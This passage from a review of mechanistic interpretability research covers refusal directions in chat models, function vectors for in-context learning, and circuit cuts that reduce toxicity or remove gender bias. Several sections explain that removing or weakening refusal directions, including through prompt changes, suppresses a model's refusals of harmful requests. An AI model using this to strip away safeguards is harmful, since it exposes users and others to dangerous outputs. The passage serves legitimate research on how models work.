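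The method also works with rules about topics. A researcher can combine conditions, so that a model refuses both hate speech and legal questions, or reverse one, so that it refuses everything except health questions. These rules work less well when topics are close in meaning. For example, restricting a model to legal opinions was harder than restricting it to hate speech, which is more distinct from the other categories. Rules that induce refusal on one topic and suppress it on another can also interfere with each other.

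*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several later refinements. AdaSteer varies the steering strength with the request, SafeSwitch uses a trained probe to decide when to intervene, and AlphaSteer learns a correction that depends on the input and is meant to leave harmless requests unaffected. ALTSTEER also steers the model to suggest a constructive alternative when it refuses.

### Judging harm and refusing

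Arditi and colleagues left open what their direction represents. It could represent either the harmfulness of a request or the model's refusal, because harmful requests differ from harmless ones in both respects.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by examining harmless requests that models refused and harmful requests that they answered. At the last token of the request, activations for the refused harmless requests mostly lay closer to the average for harmless requests, while those for the answered harmful requests mostly lay closer to the harmful average. At the last token before the reply, activations instead grouped by whether the model refused.

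Zhao and colleagues took a difference-in-means at each position to find a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2 7B, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. At the best layer in Llama 3 8B, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in 94% of cases and the refusal direction in 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

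Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction ordinarily causes refusals. To separate their effects, Zhao and colleagues appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to each request, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Steering against the refusal direction tended to produce "Certainly" even when the request was harmless, so this direction may represent a general tendency to say no.

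Arditi and colleagues extracted their direction from the tokens after the request, where activations group by whether the model refuses, so it probably has more to do with refusing than with judging harm. Zhao and colleagues used this distinction to build a classifier from the activations at the end of the request. It correctly labelled 78.5% to 100% of mistakenly refused requests as harmless, depending on the model, compared with 50% to 84.4% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text.

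### Cones of refusal directions

Refusing itself doesn't depend on one unique direction either. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for sets of perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_n$ such that every combination

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0,$$

also controls refusal, apart from the zero vector. These combinations form a cone. If $b_1$ = (1, 0) and $b_2$ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane, which includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). They found cones of up to five dimensions across the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As they added dimensions, the weakest directions in a cone had less control over refusal. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller ones.

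A cone of refusal directions could still reflect a single mechanism that responds to many similar interventions, even though the cone's basis vectors are perpendicular. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers, because those layers compute their outputs from the altered residual stream.

They therefore used a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer tested. They found several directions that nearly met this criterion and still affected refusal much more than random vectors did. Each further direction had less effect than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had more effect than removing one, which suggests that the directions act at least partly through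 different mechanisms.

An optimiser can find directions that a model never uses when it processes ordinary text. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that changes to the prompt could weaken one of the independent directions, so text input can affect at least that one. They also point out that every search used the same target responses, which may have kept the searches from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

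### Eleven kinds of refusal

All this work concerned harmful requests or requests that resemble them, but a model may also refuse a question because it is incomplete, requires an ability the model lacks, or treats the model as a person with a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular.

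Yet steering along these directions had nearly the same effect. The test set contained 100 requests that a model should decline and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. With strong steering, Gemma refused at least 92% of each group whichever direction Joad and colleagues used. Any effective vector would produce much the same result at that strength, but they found a similar trade-off at lower strengths, where refusals of requests the model should answer rose along with refusals of those it should decline. There were exceptions, such as the direction for incomplete questions in Qwen 7B, which barely changed either refusal rate.

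The wording of the refusals did change with the direction. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human, and the one for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. Directions for harmful requests produced moral judgements or warnings about safety and the law.

Sparse autoencoder features may explain why such different vectors have similar effects. Joad and colleagues found a small core of features that many kinds of refusal share, and a longer list tied to particular topics or styles. Steering along the average of ten refusal features produced the same trade-off.

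The geometry is less surprising than it looks. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a cosine similarity of 0.5 is a large overlap. If all 11 directions had a similarity of 0.5 with one another, the similarity of each with their average would be

$$\frac{1 + 10 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{11 + 110 \times 0.5}} \approx 0.74.$$

Removing the directions revealed differences that adding them had not. After Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal suppressed refusals much more broadly. Many different vectors can therefore trigger a refusal, but a vector from one kind of refusal does not account for all the others.

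### What survives of the original claim

A single direction can control the refusal behaviour that Arditi and colleagues tested. In many open chat models, adding one well-chosen direction is enough to cause refusals, and removing it prevents most refusals of harmful requests with little loss of general ability. However, the mechanism behind refusal involves more than one direction. Other directions can have the same effect, judging harm is partly separate from refusing, and some refusals depend on components outside the safety direction.

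There is good evidence that different kinds of refusal share a large component. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared safety refusals with refusals to answer questions beyond a model's knowledge. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, matched in topic and format, with one prompt for each kind of refusal and an answerable version of each. The two refusal directions had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models, measured at the layer where the directions were most similar. These values are higher than was typical in the comparison of 11 kinds of refusal, possibly because the close matching removed differences unrelated to refusing.

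The overlap between safety refusals and knowledge refusals was uneven. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. The parts specific to each kind appeared mainly in the last layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first determines that it will refuse and then determines the reason. Adding either direction generally increased refusals, strongly in Llama 3 8B and much less in Gemma 2 9B.

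*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that in reasoning models, the decision to refuse depends on the written reasoning as well as the activations. It also found that existing reasoning partly counteracts steering unless the model writes new reasoning while its activations are being steered.

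## Can a vector taken from a few attention heads make a model perform a task?

Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a language model usually continues with "dirty", although the prompt contains no instruction to give antonyms and the model's weights do not change. Picking up a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. The model has to infer the task from the examples, and this information has to reach the last token, where the model produces its answer. Only attention heads carry information from one token to another, so *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) looked for the heads that carry information about the task.

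Their experiments separate localization from intervention more clearly than the work on refusal did. They ranked heads by their effect on one kind of prompt, then tested on quite different prompts whether the top heads' outputs could make a model perform the task.

### Building a function vector

Todd and colleagues first averaged the whole activation at the last token over many antonym prompts. They then added this average to the residual stream while GPT-J processed a single word without examples. When they added it at layer 12, GPT-J gave the word's antonym 24.3% of the time. The activation therefore contains information about the task, but probably mixed with much other information. To isolate the task information, they next examined GPT-J's 448 attention heads individually.

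1. For each task $t$, they ran the model on a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts with ten correct examples each. They averaged the output $a_h$ of every head $h$ at the last token:

$$\bar a_h^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_h(p).$$

2. They shuffled the answers in other prompts, giving examples such as "hot → small, big → cold" that no longer show a rule. On each shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, they replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured the change in the probability of the right answer $y$:

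$$\mathrm{IE}(h, \tilde p) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_h := \bar a_h^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde p).$$

3. They averaged this over 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks, which gave every head one score, its average indirect effect.

4. They took the ten heads with the highest scores, the set $A$, and summed their average outputs for the task. The sum is the function vector:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in A} \bar a_h^{\,t}.$$

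The vector was added to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model (layer 9 in GPT-J).

Step 2 is a form of activation patching. The top-scoring head in GPT-J raised the probability of the right answer by only about 0.053 on average, so no single head came close to restoring a task.

The same ten heads are used for every task, and only their average outputs differ between tasks. For most tasks, adding more heads helped little. Most of the ten are in the early-middle layers, and at the last token they attend mainly to the answers in the examples ("cold" and "small"). Larger models needed more heads. For Llama 2 70B, Todd and colleagues used 100 of the 5,120.

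### Results with and without examples

The main tests covered six tasks: capitalising a word, translating it into French, giving its antonym, forming a plural, forming a past tense, and naming a country's capital. The table shows average accuracy before and after the intervention.

| Model and added vector | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, average of the whole layer | 39.1% → 79.5% | 5.5% → 9.5% |
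| GPT-J, function vector | 39.1% → 90.8% | 5.5% → 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), function vector | 32.5% → 90.7% | 6.7% → 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, function vector | 52.3% → 96.5% | 8.2% → 83.8% |

Shuffled examples make the test easier because they still show the format and the kind of word the answer should be. Without examples, the model sees only the query word in a question-and-answer frame. The choice of heads made the biggest difference in this setting, where the function vector scored 57.5% and the plain layer average scored 9.5%. This comparison may be a little unfair to the layer average, which reached 24.3% on antonyms at layer 12, but that is still only about half the function vector's 48.2%.

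These accuracies, including GPT-J's 57.5%, count only queries that the model already answers correctly when it sees ten examples. This filter seems to matter little, since accuracy dropped only slightly on a few tasks when Todd and colleagues removed it. They also scored only the first token of multi-token answers, which makes the test somewhat easier.

Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Without examples, GPT-J with a function vector got 83.2% of capitals right but 19.7% of past tenses. It averaged 46.1% on 34 further tasks, and Llama 2 70B averaged 74.2%. In GPT-J, the vectors had little effect on a few tasks, including giving synonyms and classifying the sentiment of a film review.

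In many of the further tasks, the model has to pick something out of the prompt, such as the one fruit in a list of animals. Todd and colleagues had not used tasks of this kind to rank the heads, yet the vectors worked on them too. The chosen heads therefore seem to contribute to in-context learning beyond the tasks used to find them.

### New templates and ordinary sentences

All the vectors came from prompts that used one template, with "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each answer. Todd and colleagues tested them in GPT-J on 20 other templates with different labels and separators. Adding the vectors raised average accuracy from 32.3% to 76.2% on prompts with shuffled examples, and from 6.2% to 40.0% on prompts with no examples. The results varied more between templates than between repeated runs with the original one.

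The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave an antonym of x within five tokens in 1.5% of cases without the vector and 55.2% with it. With the vector, it completed the sentence about "limitless" with "finite". After "A couple of years ago I visited x, and", where x is a country, it named the capital in 3.9% of cases without the vector and 56.7% with it. The wording mattered more for some tasks. The past-tense vector succeeded in 49.3% of cases after 'The word "x", means' but only 16.1% after "When I think of x, I usually".

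With the French vector added, GPT-J sometimes translated the word and then kept writing in French. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector captured more than the one-word translation task. They also added the vector at every new token in these tests, which may have encouraged the model to keep translating. They measured how often the intended answer appeared, but not the quality of the rest of the text, so these tests provide little evidence that the vector affects only the intended task.

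Nadaf tested whether vectors transfer between prompt templates in newer models, using eight templates for each of 12 tasks. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, antonym accuracy was 73.8% when the vector came from the test template and 74.4% when it came from another. The largest loss in that model was on translation into Spanish, where accuracy fell from 83.3% to 65.6%. But every template indicated the task ("The opposite of x is"), so the vector may only have strengthened a cue already in the prompt. In each model, steering also tended to work best on tasks that the model could already do without examples or steering (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87), which suggests that the vectors draw on existing abilities rather than add new ones. Nadaf used difference-in-means vectors, which don't involve choosing heads, so the results support the general idea of a portable task vector more than they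 support Todd and colleagues' method.

### Vectors for one concept differ between formats

Todd and colleagues changed the labels and separators, but the model still had to write the answer itself in every template. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) made larger changes in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. They presented seven concepts, such as antonyms and cause and effect, as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. They tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

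The function vector for a concept in open questions was nearly perpendicular to the one for the same concept in multiple-choice questions. But in Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for different concepts within one question type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, so a large part of the vector reflects the format. Patching activations from one format into another still identified the same heads, so the vectors differ because these heads output different things in each format.

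Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads that represent a concept in the same way across formats. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts. They scored the head by how closely these similarities matched a table marking which pairs shared a concept. They then summed the outputs of the top heads to get a concept vector. This method and the earlier one picked mostly different heads, with at most 4 of their top 20 in common in any model.

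To compare the two kinds of vector, they wrote prompts with three antonym examples, two translations into French, and then a new word. Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B tends to translate the new word. For "salty", it gave the first token of the French word a 49% probability and "sweet" 2%. The table shows which tokens' probabilities rose most, in percentage points, when an antonym vector from each format was added.

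| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice in English | an opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet", so the function vector from French prompts produced a French antonym. The one from multiple-choice prompts produced the opening bracket of an answer such as "(b)".

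Concept vectors gave more consistent results but usually had weaker effects. They can strengthen a task that the prompt already demonstrates, but they did almost nothing without examples. Choosing heads by how well they represent a concept therefore gives a different set from choosing them by their effect on the answer, and only vectors from the second set make a model perform a task without examples.

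*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracted function vectors from written instructions and compared them with those from examples. It found that the two kinds of vector depend on different but partly overlapping sets of attention heads, and that they complemented each other when used together.

### Why the vector triggers a computation

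Todd and colleagues give three reasons to think that a function vector for capitals triggers a computation in later layers. It might instead just make the names of capitals more probable, or it might be a fixed shift that moves any country's vector to that of its capital, as happens in some simple models of word meaning.

The first concerns tasks that lead back to where they started. If adding a fixed vector $v$ turned a word into its antonym, then

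$$\text{big} + v = \text{small} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{small} + v = \text{big},$$

which gives $2v = 0$. The only such shift is no shift at all, yet a single antonym vector works in both directions. The same argument applies to the days of the week, since seven steps forward lead back to the same day. Given "Sunday" without examples, GPT-J repeated "Sunday". With the vector for the next item in a sequence, it answered "Monday", and with the vector for the previous item, "Saturday".

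The second reason comes from decoding the vector. Applying GPT-J's final matrix to its vector for capitals gives "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid" as the top words, so the vector contains information about the kind of answer to give. But for South Africa, adding the vector made "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", roughly 110 times as probable and "London" less than 4 times as probable, so the model must have combined the vector with the name of the country.

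Todd and colleagues also built new vectors that decode to the same top 100 words as the originals, with the same relative probabilities. Accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms, but only from 83.2% to 58.1% for capitals. Matching the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens restored antonym accuracy to 39.6%, but so many constraints leave a vector of about 4,000 numbers little freedom to differ from the original. Nadaf's vectors are clearer evidence that the decoded words don't fully explain a vector's effect. Some that steered with over 90% accuracy decoded to meaningless fragments of words, with almost no correct answers among the top 50 tokens.

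The third reason is that the effect depends on the layer where the vector is added. Function vectors work best in early and middle layers, and their effect drops sharply about two-thirds of the way through the model. In Llama 2 70B, the drop comes after layer 48 of 80. This suggests that later layers have to compute the answer from the vector. If the vector already contained the answer, adding it near the end should work at least as well, because whatever enters the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

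### Adding and subtracting tasks

If function vectors represent tasks, it might be possible to combine them. Todd and colleagues tried this with tasks on lists of words. To make a model name the capital of the last country in a list, they computed

$$v_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, capital}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}.$$

The subtraction should cancel "take the first item" and leave "name its capital", which then combines with "take the last item". Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the model should answer "Paris". The table compares this vector with one taken directly from examples of the combined task, and with putting ten examples in the prompt. The tests included all queries, including those the model gets wrong when given examples.

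| Model and task for the last item | Ten examples | Direct vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, name its capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| GPT-J, give its antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-J, translate it into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Llama 2 70B, name its capital | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Llama 2 70B, give its antonym | 67% | 43% | 47% |
| Llama 2 70B, translate it into French | 84% | 13% | 17% |

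The combined vector sometimes worked better than even the ten examples, but it is hard to predict when it will work. The combined vector for naming the last country's capital worked well in GPT-J and Llama 2 70B, but in Llama 2 13B it reached only 37%, compared with 73% for the direct vector. Todd and colleagues suggest that combining vectors works when the model uses separate mechanisms to select a word and to transform it.

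### Does in-context learning depend on these heads?

Adding a function vector shows that the outputs of a few heads can make a model perform a task, but not that the model needs those heads to learn from examples in its prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested whether models need them by ablating heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

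They compared function-vector heads with induction heads, which many researchers had considered the main mechanism of in-context learning. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If "Space Needle" appeared earlier in a text, the head makes "Needle" more likely the next time "Space" appears. The two kinds of head are hard to tell apart by which tokens they attend to. In GPT-J, 3 of the 10 function-vector heads also behaved like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

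Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads in each model as induction heads and as function-vector heads, and took the top 2% on each score. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But the scores were correlated, and in most models the heads in each group were at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score. Removing induction heads could therefore seem to harm in-context learning only because some of them also act as function-vector heads.

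They dealt with this by removing the top heads of one kind, except any that were also in the top 2% of the other kind, using mean ablation. They then measured accuracy with ten examples per prompt on 19 tasks that they had not used to identify the function-vector heads. Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. The gap between the effects of removing function-vector heads and induction heads grew with model size, and in the smallest model the effects were similar.

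The disagreement with earlier research comes mostly from different measures of in-context learning. Some earlier studies measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more by that measure in all but the smaller models, though the difference shrank as models grew. Long texts repeat names and phrases, so it makes sense that copying helps there.

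In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads changed from strong induction heads into function-vector heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the function-vector mechanism.

Some heads that respond to the task make the model less likely to answer correctly. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models four pairs of numbers labelled A or B by a hidden rule, such as A when the sum exceeds 7. Some heads that were sensitive to the labels supported the right answer, while others, which Wang calls cancellers, suppressed it. Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across six combinations of model and task.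 In one combination, removing the supporting heads and removing the cancellers had nearly equal and opposite effects on the model's average preference for the right answer, and removing both left that preference almost unchanged.

These models were small and not very good at the tasks. The largest gain in accuracy was from 54.6% to 61.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Wang also chose candidate heads by their direct contribution to the answer, so they are not exactly the heads Todd and colleagues would have chosen. Still, one head suppressed correct answers on a rule task but supported them on antonyms. This is a problem for any method that uses one fixed set of heads for every task, because a head that helps on average may hurt performance on a particular task.

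*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identified another group of heads that produce task representations in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that they were largely distinct from the top 20 function-vector heads.

### How single examples add up

Todd and colleagues averaged over many prompts, which hides what each example contributes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, instead computed a function vector for each prompt. They also computed a vector $v_i$ for each example in it, by letting the last token attend only to that example and the query. The vector for the whole prompt was close to a weighted sum,

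$$v \approx w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_n v_n,$$

with one weight for each position in the prompt, the same across many prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the average cosine similarity between the sum and the actual vector was at least 0.925. The sum also recovered most of the actual vector's effect when they added it to prompts without examples.

Some examples influence the vector more than others. "Cut → cut" fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word", while "run → ran" fits only the first. The researchers wrote prompts with about two ambiguous examples for every clear one. Function-vector heads attended more to the clear examples, especially when later examples could draw on earlier ones. In past-tense prompts with ten examples, the three clear ones received 61% of the attention to examples, but 32% when the researchers stopped later examples from drawing on earlier ones. A few clear examples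 can therefore have a large influence on the vector. The tests covered only simple mappings from one word to another, and the sum describes how the vector forms, not how later layers use it.

### Harder tasks and other models

Most of the tasks so far have short answers that a model can give almost automatically. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) used full sentences from reviews for two tasks. The first was to find the negating word, such as "not" in "I do not call customer service often". The second was to find its scope, the part of the sentence that it negates (here, "call customer service often").

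Researchers have tested both function vectors and task vectors. Hendel, Geva and Globerson introduced task vectors in 2023, independently of the work on function vectors. A task vector is the whole residual-stream activation at the last token of a prompt with examples. Researchers replace the activation in a new prompt with a task vector, but they add a function vector to the existing activation.

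Both kinds of vector worked well for finding the negating word, with accuracies of about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3 4B. For scope, accuracy ranged from 0% to 50%, even though Yanaka and Yamamoto counted only sentences that the model handled correctly with ten examples. They suggest that accuracy may be lower because the answers are longer or because of the concept of scope itself. Length can't be the whole explanation, because function and task vectors also had little effect in GPT-J when it had to name only the last word of the scope.

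Task vectors did better than function vectors on scope and remained effective in later layers. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that replacing an activation, unlike adding a vector to it, can overwrite what earlier layers have already computed. Replacement may be less specific, though, since it also discards whatever else the activation contained.

Results also differ between models. Yin and Steinhardt found that function vectors restored most of the lost accuracy on shuffled prompts in every model they tested except Pythia 2.8B. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested function vectors, task vectors and a third steering method on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many models did not improve, and some got worse.

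## Can cutting part of a circuit remove an unwanted behaviour?

Yin and Steinhardt impaired in-context learning by removing a few attention heads. A developer might try to remove an unwanted behaviour, such as writing insults, the same way. But one head usually contributes to many behaviours, so removing it also affects text that has nothing to do with insults. The developer can be more precise by cutting only some of the connections between components, or by deleting only some of the features in their outputs.

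Researchers call the part of a model that accounts for a behaviour a circuit. A circuit is sufficient if the model keeps the behaviour when a researcher disables everything outside it, and necessary if the model loses the behaviour when a researcher disables the circuit. Suppose two separate routes through a model can each produce an insult. Either route is sufficient, but neither is necessary, so cutting one leaves the insults in place. To stop them, a researcher has to cut at least one connection in each route. Most methods for finding circuits test for sufficiency, so they may not show what to cut.

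### Cutting 12 connections in GPT-2 Small

Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, searched directly for connections whose removal stops a behaviour. They wrote GPT-2 Small as a graph with 158 nodes: the input, the output, 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. Because the residual stream is a sum, the input to a component $B$ is the sum of the outputs $v_A$ of all the nodes before it:

$$\text{input}(B) = \sum_{A \text{ before } B} v_A.$$

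Each term in such a sum is one connection, and GPT-2 Small has 11,611 connections. Cutting the connection from $A$ to $B$ removes $v_A$ from the input to $B$ but leaves it in the input to every other component. A head can therefore stop influencing one MLP while still influencing the rest of the model.

No one could try every combination of 11,611 connections. Li and colleagues instead gave each connection a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and replaced $v_A$ with

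$$w\,v_A + (1-w)\,\mu_A,$$

where $\mu_A$ is either zero or the average output of $A$. A weight of 1 keeps the connection and a weight of 0 cuts it. They then used gradient descent to find the weights that minimise

$$L_{\text{ordinary}} - \alpha L_{\text{toxic}} + \text{a penalty on the number of cuts}.$$

$L$ is the model's loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual next token. A high loss on toxic text means the model predicts such text badly. The toxic examples were 4chan posts that a classifier had rated highly toxic, and the ordinary text came from a large collection of web pages. At the end, Li and colleagues rounded every weight to 0 or 1. The search selected 12 connections to cut with zero ablation and 84 with mean ablation.

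They tested the result by giving the model new toxic prompts and scoring its continuations for toxicity from 0 to 1. The worst prompts in the table are those on which the original model scored above 0.9.

| Method | Toxicity, all toxic prompts | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text that follows toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
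| 12 connections cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 connections cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 0.631 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

Task arithmetic fine-tunes a copy of the model on toxic text, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights. Joint fine-tuning changes all the model's weights to keep the loss low on ordinary text and raise it on toxic text.

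Joint fine-tuning nearly eliminated toxicity, but it damaged the model's handling of any text that follows toxic input. Loss rose from 4.617 to 7.402, which means the model typically gives the correct next token about a sixteenth of its former probability. The model would be of little use for summarising an abusive post or replying to an abusive user. Cutting 12 connections changed the probability of the correct next token by less than 1%.

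The cut was a partial success. It had few side effects on the text tested, but continuations of the worst prompts were still fairly toxic. Li and colleagues wanted the model to have a high loss on toxic text, but cutting the 12 connections raised that loss only from 4.954 to 5.027, and cutting 84 lowered it to 4.895. The model therefore predicts toxic text about as well as before, although it writes less of it. Li and colleagues compared the cut with fine-tuning but not with random cuts of the same size, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect depends on these particular 12 connections.

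The method removed a behaviour more thoroughly from a small network that recognises handwritten digits. After Li and colleagues cut 400 of its roughly 38,000 connections, its accuracy on the digit 3 fell from nearly perfect to 21%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 99% to 97%.

As with the refusal direction, the search chose its target by the effect of intervening there, so it doesn't test a separate localization step.

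### Finding the features that a behaviour depends on

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) first found a circuit of sparse autoencoder features, and only then decided which features to remove. They used Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model, and trained autoencoders on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer. The errors, the parts of the activations that the autoencoders failed to capture, accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. The researchers kept these errors in the graph as separate nodes, so the graph gives the same output as the original model.

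Each autoencoder had 32,768 features, which is too many to patch one by one. Marks and colleagues therefore estimated the indirect effects from gradients. The gradient of a metric $m$ with respect to a feature's strength $f$ is the rate at which $m$ changes as $f$ changes. Multiplying it by the size of the change gives an estimate of the effect:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial f}\,\bigl(f_{\text{patched}} - f_{\text{clean}}\bigr).$$

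Two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass, which computes gradients, are enough to estimate every feature's effect at once.

The estimate is exact only if $m$ changes at a constant rate. Suppose $m = f^2$, and patching lowers $f$ from 3 to 0. The true effect is −9. The gradient at 3 is 6, so the estimate is 6 × (−3) = −18, twice the true value. Averaging the gradient over ten evenly spaced values of $f$ from 0 to 2.7 gives 2.7, so the estimate becomes 2.7 × (−3) = −8.1. Marks and colleagues used this slower method, called integrated gradients, because a single gradient underestimated many effects in the earliest layers.

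One test of the feature circuits was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". Fewer than 100 nodes of the feature circuit accounted for most of the model's performance on such sentences, while a circuit of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Ablating a few nodes of the feature circuit removed the ability, whereas the neuron circuit required ablating hundreds of neurons. The feature circuits therefore did well on tests of both sufficiency and necessity. The size comparison somewhat favours them, though, because an error node contains a whole vector and a neuron only one number.

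### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used these circuits to correct a classifier that relied on gender when it was meant to identify profession. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia's activations to tell professors from nurses, using biographies from Bias in Bios, a dataset labelled by profession and gender. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the labels exactly as well as profession did.

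The test set had equal numbers of biographies of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier's answers matched the person's profession in 61.9% of cases and their gender in 87.4%, so it had mostly learned to classify gender. In the group where it did worst, it got the profession right only 24.4% of the time.

The correction method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

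1. The researcher finds the feature circuit behind the classifier's accuracy, using only the biased training data. With no second prompt to patch from, the researcher estimates the effect of setting each feature to zero. The circuit had 67 features.
2. A person looks at the text that most activates each feature and at the tokens it makes more or less likely, then judges whether the feature is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 features irrelevant. One of these responded to female-related words in women's biographies and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". They kept a feature that responded to "nurse" and "RN".
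3. The researcher sets the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, the researcher retrains the linear classifier on the same biased data with those features still switched off.

The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set. A gender accuracy near 50% means that the classifier no longer relies on gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
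|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although its labelled training examples included no male nurses or female professors. Retraining on biased data was safe here because the features carrying most of the gender information had been turned off.

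Human judgement was also a good guide to which features to remove. Marks and colleagues instead tried removing the 55 features in the circuit that contributed most to gender accuracy on the balanced data. Profession accuracy was the same as when people chose the features, but accuracy for the worst group was lower.

Neurons worked much less well than features. Almost none had a meaning a person could identify, so Marks and colleagues gave up on a human-guided version. Even when they used the balanced labels to choose which neurons to remove, profession accuracy reached only 75.5%. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are hard to judge, and removing one also removes information the task needs. Raters scored interpretability from 0 to 100, giving features from this circuit an average of 81.5 and neurons an average of 36.0.

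This is better evidence than the toxicity experiment that localization can guide control, because the circuit came from biased data and a person chose what to remove by reading examples, all before the test on balanced data. But SHIFT changed the labels that a classifier assigns to biographies, which is a narrower target than the text a model writes. Marks and colleagues measured whether the cut preserved information about profession but did not measure its effect on Pythia's other abilities.

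### SHIFT in larger models and on harder problems

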